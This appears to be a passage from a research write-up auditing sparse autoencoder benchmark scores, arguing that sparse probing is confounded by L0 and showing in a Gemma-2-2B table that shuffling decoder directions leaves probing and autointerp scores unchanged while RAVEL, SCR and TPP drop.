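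Sparse probing may correlate with MCC partly because of L0. MCC rose or stayed level as L0 increased, and sparse probing does not penalise latents for being active too often. Two measures that both tend to rise with L0 will correlate even if they have little else in common. Sparse probing also failed to separate the better autoencoders from the merely good ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single covered features with over 99% accuracy on nearly all the autoencoders, although the autoencoders' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

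The reasoning is also partly circular. Part of the evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles a language model is that it reproduces SAEBench results, but the audit uses SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench scores to trust. The checks on noise and training avoid this problem because they use only language models.

A further experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows what the surviving scores don't measure. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a public autoencoder, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but had the wrong direction. He also tested an autoencoder with random weights and the same L0.

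| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the sae-probes score, the most reliable score in the audit, because it depends only on when latents are active. On the synthetic data, probing could still track the quality of decoder directions because ordinary training improves the encoder and decoder together. But a high sae-probes score does not guarantee that a latent's direction is correct, and steering uses that direction. RAVEL does depend on the directions, but it is one of the two scores that nobody can check against synthetic ground truth.
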